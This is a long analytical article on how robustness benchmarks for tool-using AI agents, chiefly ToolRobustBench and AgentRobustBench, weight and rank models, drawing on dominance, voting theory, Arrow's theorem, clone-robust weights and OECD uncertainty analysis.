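These are the closest comparisons. Of all 21 pairs, 18 keep their order when up to a quarter of the weight is shifted, so the ranking depends much less on the weights than the count of dominated pairs suggests. A smaller shift can reverse the other three pairs, which are all neighbours in the ranking and don't include either of the top two models.

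Foster and colleagues applied the measure to the United Nations' Human Development Index, which averaged health, education and living standards for each of 177 countries. One country dominated the other in 69.7 per cent of all pairs, but in only 4 of the 45 pairs among the top ten. Composites rank very different alternatives reliably but do worse on similar ones, and a buyer with a shortlist is usually comparing similar ones.

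One weakness of dominance is that it ignores how large a difference is. Claude-sonnet-4-6 dominates deepseek-v4-flash partly because it scores 0.785 to 0.783 on user intent, which is 452 successes against 451 in 576 attempts each. Deepseek-v4-pro would dominate qwen-plus if it had succeeded on two more of its 432 tool-interface tasks. Repeating the experiment could easily change the count of seven. Theorists have proposed voting rules and duplicate-resistant weights for ranking alternatives that dominance leaves undecided.

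### From 0.979 to 0.142

The average model succeeds on 0.979 of clean tasks and has an overall robustness score of 0.708. The average is 0.455 on the tool-output family and 0.142 on one of its subtypes, evidence loss, which deletes fields or supporting details from the data that a tool returns. Evidence loss makes up a quarter of that family, so its nominal weight in the overall score is 6.25 per cent. A model that raised its success on evidence loss by 0.50 would gain only 0.031 overall.

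The tool-output family score hides nearly as much variation as the composite. Rearranged data, another subtype in this family, averages 0.460, which leaves an average of about 0.61 for wrong values and competing results. A reader who sees only the family's 0.455 would underestimate agents on those two and greatly overestimate them on missing data. The runtime family has a similar spread, with 0.469 for conflicting attempts and about 0.80 for the other two subtypes. The three tool-interface subtypes all score between 0.90 and 0.93, so breaking that family down would add little.

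A low family score may be partly due to failures that also occur without perturbation. Deepseek-v4-flash scores 0.319 on tool output, the lowest of the seven models, but it solved only 36 of the 48 clean tasks in that family, while every other model solved at least 47. Its success rate fell by 0.431 from its clean rate of 0.750. Claude-sonnet-4-6, the best model in the family, fell by 0.432, from 1.000 to 0.568. The perturbations therefore lowered both models' success rates by almost the same amount, and the gap between them was already present on the clean tasks. The published clean score for deepseek-v4-flash, 0.927, doesn't show this because it averages over all four families. Zheng and colleagues mention that they accessed the models through different providers and that compatibility problems may account for some of the variation between them.

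### Whether the evidence-loss score is fair

An agent isn't at fault for failing to report a value that the tester has deleted, so Zheng and colleagues checked in two ways whether the answers were still recoverable. They counted the tasks that at least one of the seven models solved, and they had a person judge 60 altered returns, 20 at each severity, as recoverable, partly recoverable or not recoverable.

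| Severity | Solved by at least one model | At least partly recoverable, by human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 23 of 48 (47.9%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Medium | 25 of 48 (52.1%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Heavy | 1 of 48 (2.1%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |

ToolRobustBench concludes that the failures do not come from systematically unrecoverable tasks, but the evidence for this is weak at heavy severity. The annotator found nothing to recover in 13 of the 20 cases, and with so few cases the true share of recoverable ones could be anywhere from about 18 to 57 per cent. The published figures also combine "partly" with "fully" recoverable cases, while a model must return the complete expected result to succeed. However, the models had more to work with than the annotator, who saw only the altered return and not the user's request or other context.

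Average success is low even without the heavy cases. Models solved almost none of those, so the overall average of 0.142 implies an average of about 0.21 on the light and medium cases. The annotator judged 34 of the 40 light and medium returns at least partly recoverable. Even if some were only partly recoverable, the models found far less than the data contained. Claude-sonnet-4-6 did best, with 27.8 per cent over all severities, and was the only model to solve 21 of the 49 tasks that at least one model solved.

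Unrecoverable cases lower the highest possible overall score only slightly. If the annotator judged these cases correctly, a perfect agent would score about 0.68 on evidence loss, 0.92 on tool output and 0.98 overall.

When data are missing, it is less clear that an agent should recover the answer. A careful assistant might query the tool again or tell the user that the record is incomplete. ToolRobustBench allows no second query and counts only the expected result as a success. *OccuBench* (2026), which tests agents on simulated professional tasks, also truncates data without any error message, but a repeated query returns the full result, and the correct response is to notice the problem and ask again. *Claw-Eval* (2026) includes only server errors and delays in its robustness score, and separately gives credit to an agent that flags stale or contradictory content or declines to act on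 it.

The choice of what counts as success can even change which family of perturbations looks worst. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) gave six models 24 multi-step tasks and introduced one fault into each faulty run: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a plausible but wrong value. It then compared the final state of the files, bookings and other records with that of an undisturbed run by the same model. Two undisturbed runs matched in 63.3 per cent of cases. Runs with a wrong value matched an undisturbed run in 60.4 per cent of cases, which is within ordinary variation, and runs with a missing tool did so in 39.9 per cent.

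By that measure, corrupted output looks almost harmless. Kraishan points out that if an agent only reads a wrong value, the error may change what the agent tells the user without changing anything in its environment. Agents treated the wrong values as a problem in only 58.8 per cent of trials, compared with 91.3 per cent for explicit errors. They also reported problems in 26.8 per cent of trials where the call had succeeded. The results do not conflict, because the faults in the two benchmarks differ and Kraishan's agents could make further calls after the fault. An operator whose agent writes reports should worry about unnoticed wrong values even if the final state of the database looks fine.

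### Two disturbances at once

A breakdown by family shows how an agent copes with one kind of disturbance at a time. Zheng and colleagues also tested five pairs of subtypes from different families, such as a contradictory request followed by competing results. They ran each pair at medium and heavy severity, with 16 tasks per model.

| Severity | Success on the pair | Weaker of the two alone | Mean of the two alone |
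|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.448 | 0.621 | 0.754 |
| Heavy | 0.200 | 0.292 | 0.507 |

A reader who took an agent's weaker result as a forecast for the pair would therefore be too optimistic, by 0.173 at medium severity. Some of that gap would arise even if the two disturbances had nothing to do with each other, because an agent has to survive both. Luo, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *MedDialBench*, use a ratio that allows for this:

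$$\frac{O}{E} = \frac{s_{ab}\, s_0}{s_a\, s_b}$$

Here $s_0$ is success without disturbance, $s_a$ and $s_b$ are success under each disturbance alone, and $s_{ab}$ is success under both. A ratio of 1 means the effects are independent, and a lower ratio means the disturbances make each other worse.

This calculation can be done roughly for ToolRobustBench from the published averages. At medium severity, the stronger result of each pair averages 0.887, so independent effects would give 0.621 × 0.887 / 0.979, or about 0.56. The observed 0.448 is 80 per cent of that, so the disturbances do seem to make each other worse. At heavy severity, independent effects would give 0.215, and the observed 0.200 is 93 per cent of that, so most of the shortfall there is what the two disturbances would cause if they acted independently. A proper calculation would need the results for each model and pair, since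 averages can hide differences between them.

The damage was greatest when competing results in the tool output followed either a contradictory request or a choice between similar tools. The agent then had to choose between candidate answers when the request or the choice of tool was already unclear. In two of the ten combinations of pair and severity, success was higher than under the weaker disturbance alone. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to scores that were already near the floor, or to clearer error signals in the combined version.

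Luo and colleagues tested five models as doctors interviewing simulated patients, who could withhold facts, deny findings, ramble or invent symptoms. They found that interactions between these behaviours depended on invented symptoms. The three combinations that included them had ratios between 0.70 and 0.81, while the other three stayed near 1. Among cases that a model diagnosed correctly with a cooperative patient and under each of two behaviours separately, 40.9 per cent failed when the behaviours were combined and one of them was inventing symptoms. For the other combinations, the failure rate was between 11 and 16 per cent. Medical interviews are very different from tool calls, but in both benchmarks the worst combinations contained misleading information.

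Adding pairs of perturbations to the breakdown would make it much longer, since the 14 subtypes of ToolRobustBench form 73 pairs across families, even before counting severity levels. Some of these pairs are impossible, because an unavailable service returns no output to corrupt. Zheng and colleagues chose their five pairs partly for interpretability and left out mixtures with near-zero success, so their averages do not describe a typical pair. Ordinary software testing gives some reason to stop at pairs. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors cause most software failures, and progressively fewer failures require three or more. It also warns that testing only pairs misses many failures, and nobody has established that agents follow the same pattern.

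### Choosing a repair from the diagnosis

ToolRobustBench also records where each failed call first went wrong. An agent that picks the travel-time tool instead of the route calculator will often send the wrong arguments too, and a simple error log would record the failure as an argument error. The scoring program uses fixed rules to trace the visible error back to the earliest stage that could have caused it. By this method, 89.9 per cent of failures under user-intent perturbations began with choosing the wrong tool.

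Zheng and colleagues tested two repairs on gpt-5.4-mini, each on 30 tasks. For the tool-interface family, they put plain aliases next to the disguised tool names, and the number of successes rose from 21 to 30. For the user-intent family, they told the model to reason step by step about the arguments, and the number stayed at 21. Both results could be expected from the diagnosis, since only the first repair addressed the choice of tool.

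The first result is unlikely to be luck, because all nine failed tasks then succeeded and no successful task began to fail. But the aliases partly undo the perturbation, so their success confirms where the fault lay without making the model better at reading obscure names. An operator who controls the tool names can still use the fix. The second result is weaker evidence, because a modest improvement might not show up in 30 tasks. Zheng and colleagues also did not try a repair aimed at tool choice on the user-intent tasks, which would have tested the diagnosis more directly.

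In a larger check of 98 failed calls, Zheng and colleagues asked whether correcting the output at the diagnosed stage would have rescued the task. It would have in 71 cases. Of these, 48 had only one fault, so correcting it was almost certain to work. The 28 calls in which one early error seemed to have caused later ones are more informative, and correcting the early error rescued 23 of them. The remaining 22 calls each had several independent faults, and no single correction rescued any of them.

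## Rules proposed for choosing weights and rankings

Small changes in the weights reverse the order of the closest pairs of agents in ToolRobustBench, and several researchers have looked for a less arbitrary rule than equal weighting. Most of them borrow from social choice theory, which studies how a group can combine its members' preferences into one decision. Here, each perturbation family is treated as a voter that ranks the agents from best to worst, and a voting rule combines these rankings into one.

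### Families as voters

An average counts a 0.10 gain in success under runtime faults the same as a 0.10 gain on vague requests. Rankings don't need this assumption because they record only which agent did better. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a main reason for combining results by voting, especially when a benchmark mixes measures with no common unit, such as accuracy and running time.

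The table converts Zheng and colleagues' family scores into ranks. All ToolRobustBench results in this section are calculations from those scores, and Zheng and colleagues did not publish these results.

| Model | Tool interface | User intent | Tool output | Runtime | Sum of places | Place by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
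| qwen-plus | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 7 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 19 | 3 |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 2 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 20 | 6 |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 21 | 5 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 6 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 23 | 7 |

*Pairwise majority* compares two agents at a time and favours the one that does better in more families. Qwen-plus beats gpt-5.4-mini in three of the four families, although gpt-5.4-mini has the higher mean. The rule does not count the size of each lead. Gpt-5.4-mini leads by 0.123 on tool output, while qwen-plus's three leads add up to 0.101. One of those three leads comes from runtime faults, where qwen-plus succeeded in 308 of 432 attempts and gpt-5.4-mini in 306. With three more successes there, gpt-5.4-mini would have tied, because each agent would have led in two families.

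The *Borda rule* adds up each agent's ranks across the perturbation types, and the lowest sum wins. Claude-sonnet-4-6 wins with 7, ahead of deepseek-v4-pro with 8. If deepseek-v4-flash is removed, deepseek-v4-pro moves up from fourth to third on tool interface and the two leaders tie at 7, although their own scores have not changed. A developer could exploit this by entering extra models. Two weak models that ranked between the leaders on user intent, and below both of them elsewhere, would raise Claude's sum to 9, and deepseek-v4-pro would win with 8.

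### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that problems of this kind affect every voting rule. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, restate his theorem for benchmarks. With at least two voters and at least three agents to rank, no method that works only from the voters' rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts every possible combination of rankings (universal domain).
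- It always produces a complete ranking without contradictions (social ordering).
- If every voter places agent A above agent B, so does the result (weak Pareto).
- The order of A and B depends only on how the voters order those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No single voter decides every comparison (non-dictatorship).

The Borda rule breaks the fourth condition, as the comparison of the two leading agents shows. Ranking the agents by tool output alone would meet the first four conditions but break the last.

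Pairwise majority breaks the second requirement because it can rank models in a circle. Gordienko and colleagues found an example in HELM, a suite that records several measures for each language model. They compared three models on its formal logic questions by accuracy, speed and length of output. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. When they searched combinations of three accuracy and efficiency measures, they found circles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

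The pairwise comparisons in ToolRobustBench don't form a cycle, but they contain a milder contradiction. Gpt-5.4-mini and deepseek-v4-flash tie at two families each, and deepseek-v4-flash also ties with gemini-2.5-pro. Yet gpt-5.4-mini beats gemini-2.5-pro by three families to one, so the ties cannot mean equal rank.

Arrow's theorem does not apply to the plain mean, which uses the size of the scores as well as their order. With fixed weights and unscaled scores, adding an agent can't change the order of two others, as it can under Borda. But the mean assumes that a point of success is worth a fixed amount in each family. For anyone who finds that assumption reasonable, Arrow's theorem is not a reason to switch to voting.

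### Voting on language benchmarks

Rofin and colleagues applied voting rules to the public leaderboards of GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests that rank systems by their mean score. The human baseline on GLUE rose 13 places, to second, under the plurality rule, which counts first places, and the Dowdall rule, which gives one point for a first place, half a point for a second, a third of a point for a third and so on. On SuperGLUE, the human baseline came first under both of those rules and under the Copeland rule, which subtracts the number of rivals that beat a system from the number it beats. Researchers had taken the mean scores as a sign that machines had overtaken people on these tests, but that conclusion depends on which rule is used.

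Some of the rules distinguish systems poorly. The minimax rule, which judges each system by its heaviest pairwise defeat, left 21 of the 30 GLUE systems tied with others. Rofin and colleagues also tested whether adding systems changes the order of those already ranked. They started with two randomly chosen systems, added the rest one at a time, and counted how often the order of the first two changed. Over 50 runs on GLUE, the order changed an average of about 8 times per run under Borda, about 9 under Dowdall, about 3 under Copeland and minimax, and zero under the mean.

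They also searched for weights that would make a given system beat every rival in a weighted majority vote. On SuperGLUE, such weights existed for 10 of the 22 systems. T5, for example, wins if two measures each get half the weight and the others get none. A developer could use the same search to find weights that flatter its own system, so winning weights mean little unless they match some user's needs.

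The search for weights that put a model first is more informative when it finds none. In ToolRobustBench, only claude-sonnet-4-6 and deepseek-v4-pro can come first on a weighted mean. One of these two dominates each of the other models except qwen-plus. A blend of one fifth of claude-sonnet-4-6's scores and four fifths of deepseek-v4-pro's exceeds qwen-plus's score in every family, so at least one of the two has a higher mean than qwen-plus under any weights. If the measured scores are accurate, a buyer who wants a single agent can rule out the other five without choosing weights.

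Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their re-rankings show how much the choice of rule matters but not which rule is best, because nobody has a correct ranking to check the rules against. They recommend choosing a rule by purpose. Plurality suits a user who wants the best system on individual tasks, while the threshold rule, which favours the system with the fewest last places, suits one who wants to avoid a system that does badly on some tasks.

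### Why disagreement makes rankings unstable

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, tested how common such instability is. They call a benchmark *cardinal* if it combines scores and *ordinal* if it combines rankings. A benchmark's *diversity* is how differently its tasks rank the models, and its *sensitivity* is how much irrelevant changes affect the final ranking. Their research group's software package, *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024), lists adding weak models and changing a metric in ways that should not matter as examples of irrelevant changes. Such metric changes can disturb cardinal benchmarks as well.

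Zhang and Hardt studied seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks and found, as one would expect, that the more diverse ones were more sensitive to small changes. If every task ranks the models in the same order, any sensible rule will return that order. If the tasks disagree, each model's strengths and weaknesses offset one another, so the totals end up close together and a small change can reverse the ranking.

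Robustness benchmarks are probably fairly diverse, since testers choose perturbation families that disturb different parts of an agent's work. In ToolRobustBench, the tool-interface and tool-output families rank 11 of the 21 pairs of models in opposite order. Removing one of these families would make the ranking steadier, but the benchmark would no longer measure an ability that the other family does not cover. A breakdown is also most useful when families rank models differently.

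Gordienko and colleagues ask when voting does work. Arrow's first condition requires a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings, but real benchmarks may produce only combinations that voting can handle. One example is *single-peaked* rankings, where the models can be lined up in one order so that each measure ranks one model highest and, on each side of that model, ranks the others lower the farther away they are.

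Their example uses HELM's questions on human ageing. GPT-4-1106 ranks first on accuracy, GPT-4-0613 on output length and GPT-3.5 on speed. All three rankings are single-peaked when the models are arranged in that order. Comparing the models in pairs by majority puts GPT-4-0613 first, GPT-3.5 second and GPT-4-1106 third, without a contradiction. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that an odd number of voters with single-peaked rankings always produces a consistent majority order. Pairwise majority then meets all of Arrow's conditions except the first.

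To see how often this happens, Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures from HELM. The rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects for 40.9 per cent of the combinations, but this figure hides a sharp divide:

| Measures combined | Combinations tested | Single-peaked in all 57 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy measures only | 415 | 99.0% |
| At least one efficiency measure | 3,071 | 33.1% |

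The accuracy measures differ mainly in how much extra text or formatting they allow around a correct answer, so they rank models almost identically. Voting is therefore safest when the measures already largely agree. However, majority votes often produce a consistent order even when the rankings are not single-peaked. With one accuracy and two efficiency measures, only 39.8 per cent of the individual subject results were single-peaked, but 80.8 per cent gave a consistent majority order. Gordienko and colleagues tested mostly sets of three to five models, and larger sets met the conditions less often.

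The rankings in ToolRobustBench are not single-peaked. If they were, the models could be arranged in a line with every perturbation family's lowest-ranked model at one end or the other, so at most two different models could come last. In ToolRobustBench, three models come last: gpt-5.4-mini on tool interface, gemini-2.5-flash on user intent, and deepseek-v4-flash on the other two families. Ties are also possible because the number of families, four, is even.

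For such cases, Gordienko and colleagues suggest finding the smallest group of models whose members all beat every model outside it. In ToolRobustBench, this group is claude-sonnet-4-6 and deepseek-v4-pro, which tie with each other. The same two models can lead on a weighted mean, so averages and votes would give a buyer the same shortlist. The tie is fragile because deepseek-v4-pro leads under runtime faults by a single success, 323 to 322.

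### Weights that near-duplicates share

Testers who use a voting rule must still decide how many votes each kind of disturbance gets. If a tester counted the tool-interface family twice, the plain mean of the resulting five scores would put qwen-plus ahead of gpt-5.4-mini by 0.751 to 0.741. Rofin and colleagues met the same problem when they ranked seven language models by performance, efficiency and fairness. They had four efficiency measures for each task, so an unweighted Borda count favoured small, fast models. Giving the three criteria weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 changed the order, and combining the measures within each criterion first changed the winner again.

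Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, propose a formula that makes similar tasks share their weight. The user first places each task as a point in a space, with similar tasks close together, and draws a ball of radius $r$ around each point. Every location inside at least one ball has one vote, which it splits equally among the tasks whose balls contain it. A task's weight is its share of all the votes:

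$$w(x) = \frac{1}{V}\int_{B_r(x)} \frac{1}{n(z)}\,dz$$

Here $B_r(x)$ is the ball around task $x$, $n(z)$ is the number of balls that contain location $z$, and $V$ is the total volume the balls cover.

Suppose three tasks lie on a line at positions 0, 1 and 10, and the radius is 1. Each ball is then an interval of length 2. The first two overlap by 1, so the three together cover a length of 5. The first task gets all the votes from the stretch that only its ball covers and half of those from the overlap, which makes 1.5 out of 5, or 30 per cent. The second task also gets 30 per cent, and the isolated third gets 40. If the first two tasks coincided, they would get 25 per cent each and the third would get 50. If they were at least 2 apart, each of the three would get a third.

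When the other families are far apart, the formula gives each copy of the duplicated tool-interface family a weight of one eighth and every other family a weight of one quarter. This restores the original means and puts gpt-5.4-mini back in third place.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that the formula has desirable properties when distances are ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) ones. Every task keeps some weight, tasks in symmetrical positions have equal weights, and near-identical tasks have nearly equal weights. A slight change to a task changes the weights only slightly, and adding a near-copy hardly affects the weights of tasks more than $2r$ away. If distance is instead the sum of the differences along each axis, as when walking along a street grid, tasks in symmetrical positions can receive different weights. Exact calculation is likely to be too slow for large sets of tasks, so Berriaud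 and Wattenhofer estimate the weights by random sampling.

The formula protects a benchmark from padding with near-copies, but the user must still choose the distance measure and the radius, and those choices can decide the ranking. Two families could count as similar if the same models do well on both. By that measure, tool output and runtime are the closest pair in ToolRobustBench, with a correlation of 0.68, though seven models are too few to estimate it well. If these two families counted as full duplicates, each would have a weight of one sixth and the other two families one third each, and qwen-plus would overtake gpt-5.4-mini by 0.760 to 0.748. If similarity instead depended on where the disturbance enters the agent's work, the four families would be about equally far apart and keep equal weights.

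### Reporting a range of ranks

The OECD regards all weights as value judgements, but its handbook supports composites as long as builders make the whole process transparent. The OECD asks builders to document their weights and combining rule, then recalculate the index under other reasonable choices, such as leaving out single indicators, changing the weights, or replacing the arithmetic mean with a geometric mean or a ranking-based method. Builders can then publish each country's rank with a range around it. The OECD calls this uncertainty analysis, and uses the term sensitivity analysis for measuring how much each choice contributes to the variation. It adds that very few builders of composites consider this uncertainty.

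A small version is easy to calculate for ToolRobustBench. The table covers eleven rankings, based on the published mean, the mean with each family in turn left out or counted twice, the geometric mean and the Borda count.

| Model | Published rank | Range over eleven rankings |
|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 1 | 1 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 2 | 2 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 3 | 3–5 |
| qwen-plus | 4 | 3–5 |
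| gemini-2.5-pro | 5 | 4–6 |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 6 | 4–7 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 7 | 6–7 |

Gpt-5.4-mini ranks above qwen-plus in eight of the eleven rankings and below it in three. Whether to include tool output matters most. Without tool output, gpt-5.4-mini falls from third to fifth and deepseek-v4-flash rises from sixth to fourth.

This practice needs no new theory and suits a public leaderboard better than the voting rules, because it keeps the familiar score and adds one column. However, the ranges depend on which alternatives the analyst tries. Claude-sonnet-4-6 stays first throughout the table, but none of the eleven rankings gives user intent more than 40 per cent of the weight. If user intent receives more than about 57 per cent and the remaining weight is divided equally, deepseek-v4-pro ranks first. The ranges also leave out chance variation in the test results, which the OECD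 would include as another source of uncertainty.

### Asking users for the weights

Whether a weight is reasonable depends on how often each disturbance occurs in a given deployment and how much harm a failure does there. A company whose customers write confusing messages but whose database returns clean records might well choose 57 per cent for user intent. Voting rules, distances between tasks and ranges of ranks measure neither frequency nor harm.

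The OECD handbook describes ways to set weights by asking people directly. In a *budget allocation*, experts divide a fixed number of points among the indicators according to importance. The handbook recommends this for at most 10 to 12 indicators, because longer lists strain the experts too much. ToolRobustBench's four families are well within that limit, but its 14 subtypes exceed it. Opinion polls cost less and can reach more people.

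Even then, the points may not mean what the experts intended. People usually assign points by importance, but a weighted mean uses the weights as rates of exchange, an inconsistency the OECD notes. If an expert gives user intent 40 points and the other three families 20 each, an agent can make up for losing one percentage point of success on user intent by gaining two on tool output. An expert who meant only that understanding requests matters most may not accept that exchange. It would be better to ask how many extra failures on bad tool output the expert would tolerate to avoid one misunderstood request. If the expert thinks no gain on tool output can make up for a misunderstood request, the score needs a minimum success rate for user intent rather than a larger weight.

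## AgentRobustBench: training on the families that the score counts

Many benchmarks report the share of all test cases that an agent gets right, so each perturbation family's weight is set by its share of the cases rather than chosen. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculate the headline score in *AgentRobustBench* this way. They also trained a small model on most of the benchmark's perturbation types, so readers can compare its progress on those types with its progress on the rest.

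### Weights set by sample count

First released in May 2026, AgentRobustBench starts from 199 clean tasks drawn from five older tool-use benchmarks. In one task, a user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the agent has to pick the right tool from a list and call it with the right arguments. Zhou and colleagues disturb the tasks in 22 ways, which they sort into four groups:

- *Observation* perturbations add typing errors to the request, or reword the request or the tools' documentation.
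- *Action* perturbations add a tool with the same name as the correct one, or several similar tools.
- *Reward* perturbations change the tools' names and their advertised cost or speed, so that a wrong tool looks attractive. (The name comes from a mathematical model of decision-making and does not refer to rewards in training.)
- *Transition* perturbations return an error, such as a timeout, after the agent's first tool call. The agent then gets one more turn.

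The headline score is the share of correct answers over all 3,522 perturbed samples. If group $g$ has $n_g$ samples and the agent's accuracy there is $a_g$, then

$$C = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{3522}\, a_g$$

The table compares these weights with those from counting all 22 types equally. The sample counts for the groups come from adding up the published results for each type.

| Group | Types | Samples | Weight in headline | Weight if types count equally |
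|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 4 | 796 | 22.6% | 18.2% |
| Action | 6 | 836 | 23.7% | 27.3% |
| Reward | 6 | 696 | 19.8% | 27.3% |
| Transition | 6 | 1,194 | 33.9% | 27.3% |

Transition errors have the largest weight because they are easy to produce. The test program only has to return a different error message, so each of the six types applies to all 199 tasks. A reward perturbation needs a task with a suitable rival tool, so each type applies to only 102 or 144 tasks. If Zhou and colleagues added a seventh error message, the transition group's weight would rise to 37 per cent without anyone having decided that server errors mattered more.

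### A tie between opposite profiles

Zhou and colleagues tested 21 models. Two of the top three, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, are open models from Alibaba with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Their headline scores are almost equal, and so are their clean scores.

| | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Headline (95% interval) | 0.529 ± 0.016 | 0.524 ± 0.017 |
| Clean (95% interval) | 0.749 ± 0.060 | 0.754 ± 0.058 |
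| Observation | 0.710 | 0.730 |
| Action | 0.605 | 0.650 |
| Reward | 0.284 | 0.388 |
| Transition | 0.498 | 0.377 |

The smaller model does better only on transition errors, but that group has enough samples to put it ahead by 20 correct answers out of 3,522. The larger model leads by 0.536 to 0.524 if the four groups count equally, and by 0.526 to 0.511 if all 22 types do. Removing any one of three error messages (timeouts, rate limits or server errors) would also give Qwen3-32B the higher headline score.

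The two models' headline intervals overlap almost completely, so their order means little. As with ToolRobustBench, the same tasks recur throughout, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

The gap on transition errors is much firmer. Even if the six errors always gave the same result on a given task, leaving only 199 independent cases, the gap of 0.121 would be about 2.5 standard errors. The intervals that Zhou and colleagues report for each group's drop from the clean score are less decisive. The transition drops are 0.250 ± 0.067 for Qwen3-14B and 0.377 ± 0.066 for Qwen3-32B, while the reward drops are 0.464 ± 0.070 and 0.366 ± 0.070. Both pairs of intervals overlap, partly because every drop includes the uncertainty of a clean score based on only 199 tasks.

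An operator with unreliable servers would have reason to prefer the smaller model, while one with many similarly named tools would have reason to prefer the larger. Results also vary within the groups. Most of Qwen3-14B's lead on transition errors comes from timeouts (0.729 to 0.472) and rate limits (0.492 to 0.201), and it does slightly worse than the other model when the server rejects its credentials.

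The reward group also contains two types that abbreviate the correct tool's name. They make up 41 per cent of the reward samples, and no model scores above 0.22 on either. In the paper's example, the user asks for the capital of Brazil and the model calls *country_info.capital*. It gets no credit because the test accepts only a competing tool with an abbreviated name, *cou_info.cap*. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to a bias towards familiar names. But the request as printed does not mention cost, so a user might have been happy with the model's choice.

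### Leaving out a group

Zhou and colleagues also report *retention*, the ratio of perturbed to clean accuracy, weighting each group equally. Their figure covers the observation, action and reward groups but omits transition errors. They note the omission in the caption, but in the abstract they say only that their trained model keeps roughly three-quarters of its clean accuracy. The table gives retention recalculated with all four groups. ToolRL-DR-Full is their model trained on perturbed examples, and ToolRL-Clean is the baseline, given the same kind of training on undisturbed examples.

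| Model | Three groups | All four groups |
|---|---|---|
| ToolRL-DR-Full | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| ToolRL-Clean | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| SFT-Clean-4k-3B | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Including transition errors lowers the trained model's retention, but it lowers the baseline's slightly more, so leaving them out does not exaggerate the benefit of the training. Leaving them out also doesn't favor the trained model over Qwen3-32B, whose retention is well above the trained model's without transition errors and just below it with them.

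The omission matters most for SFT-Clean-4k-3B, which learned by *supervised fine-tuning*, or imitating examples of correct tool calls. On three groups it does only a little worse than ToolRL-Clean, which learned by *reinforcement learning*, or trial and error with rewards for correct calls. But after a transition error, SFT-Clean-4k-3B gets only about 2 per cent of its answers right. Someone choosing between the two training methods from the three-group figure would miss the largest difference between them.

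### What the training improved

To train ToolRL-DR-Full, Zhou and colleagues borrowed *domain randomisation* from robotics, where engineers vary the conditions in a simulator so that a robot can cope with the real world. They started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, and kept the published ToolRL training program but replaced its clean examples with 3,905 perturbed ones, spread evenly over the 16 observation, action and reward types. They left out the six transition types, which occur only while a tool is running and so can't be written into fixed training examples. The training tasks differed from the test tasks.

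| Group | In training? | Starting model | ToolRL-Clean | ToolRL-DR-Full | Extra correct answers over ToolRL-Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Yes | 0.594 | 0.618 | 0.634 | 13 |
| Action | Yes | 0.413 | 0.495 | 0.496 | 1 |
| Reward | Yes | 0.162 | 0.188 | 0.312 | 86 |
| Transition | No | 0.371 | 0.323 | 0.412 | 106 |
| Headline | | 0.390 | 0.404 | 0.463 | 206 |

The headline score rose by 5.9 points, and about half of the extra correct answers came from the group that was not in the training data. The drop from clean accuracy under transition errors shrank from 31.5 to 23.1 points, or by about 27 per cent. The groups used in training improved unevenly. Reward perturbations account for 86 of their 100 extra correct answers, and the six types of action perturbation in the training data account for one.

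This is good evidence that the model did not merely learn the test's perturbations, but it is less impressive when compared with the starting model. Before any tool training, the model's drop under transition errors was 23.7 points, almost the same as ToolRL-DR-Full's. Training on clean examples made the drop larger, and training on perturbed ones mostly avoided that increase. ToolRL-DR-Full still answers a larger share of transition samples correctly than the starting model (0.412 against 0.371), but its clean accuracy is higher by nearly as much.

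Zhou and colleagues also trained a version on a roughly even mixture of clean and perturbed examples. They conclude that more perturbation in training gives smaller drops. That holds for the reward group, where the drop is 36.4 points with the mixture and 33.1 with perturbed examples alone. But under transition errors the drops are almost the same, at 23.2 points with the mixture and 23.1 with perturbed examples alone.

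### Fewer omitted calls, more wrong ones

Zhou and colleagues explain the gain on transition errors by persistence. When a balance enquiry timed out, for example, ToolRL-Clean asked the user to supply the account token again instead of repeating the call. Converting the percentages that they report into counts gives the following outcomes for the 1,194 transition samples:

| Outcome after the error | ToolRL-Clean | ToolRL-DR-Full |
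|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 386 | 492 |
| No call | 380 | 240 |
| Wrong call | 428 | 462 |

ToolRL-DR-Full stops without making a call less often than the baseline, and most of its extra calls are correct. But it also makes 34 more wrong calls, and the headline metric scores both a wrong call and no call as zero. In a real booking system, a call to the wrong tool or with the wrong arguments could change someone's reservation, while an agent that stops only leaves the job undone. If a wrong call does more than about four times as much harm as no call, ToolRL-DR-Full does more total harm than the baseline after transition errors, despite its higher score.

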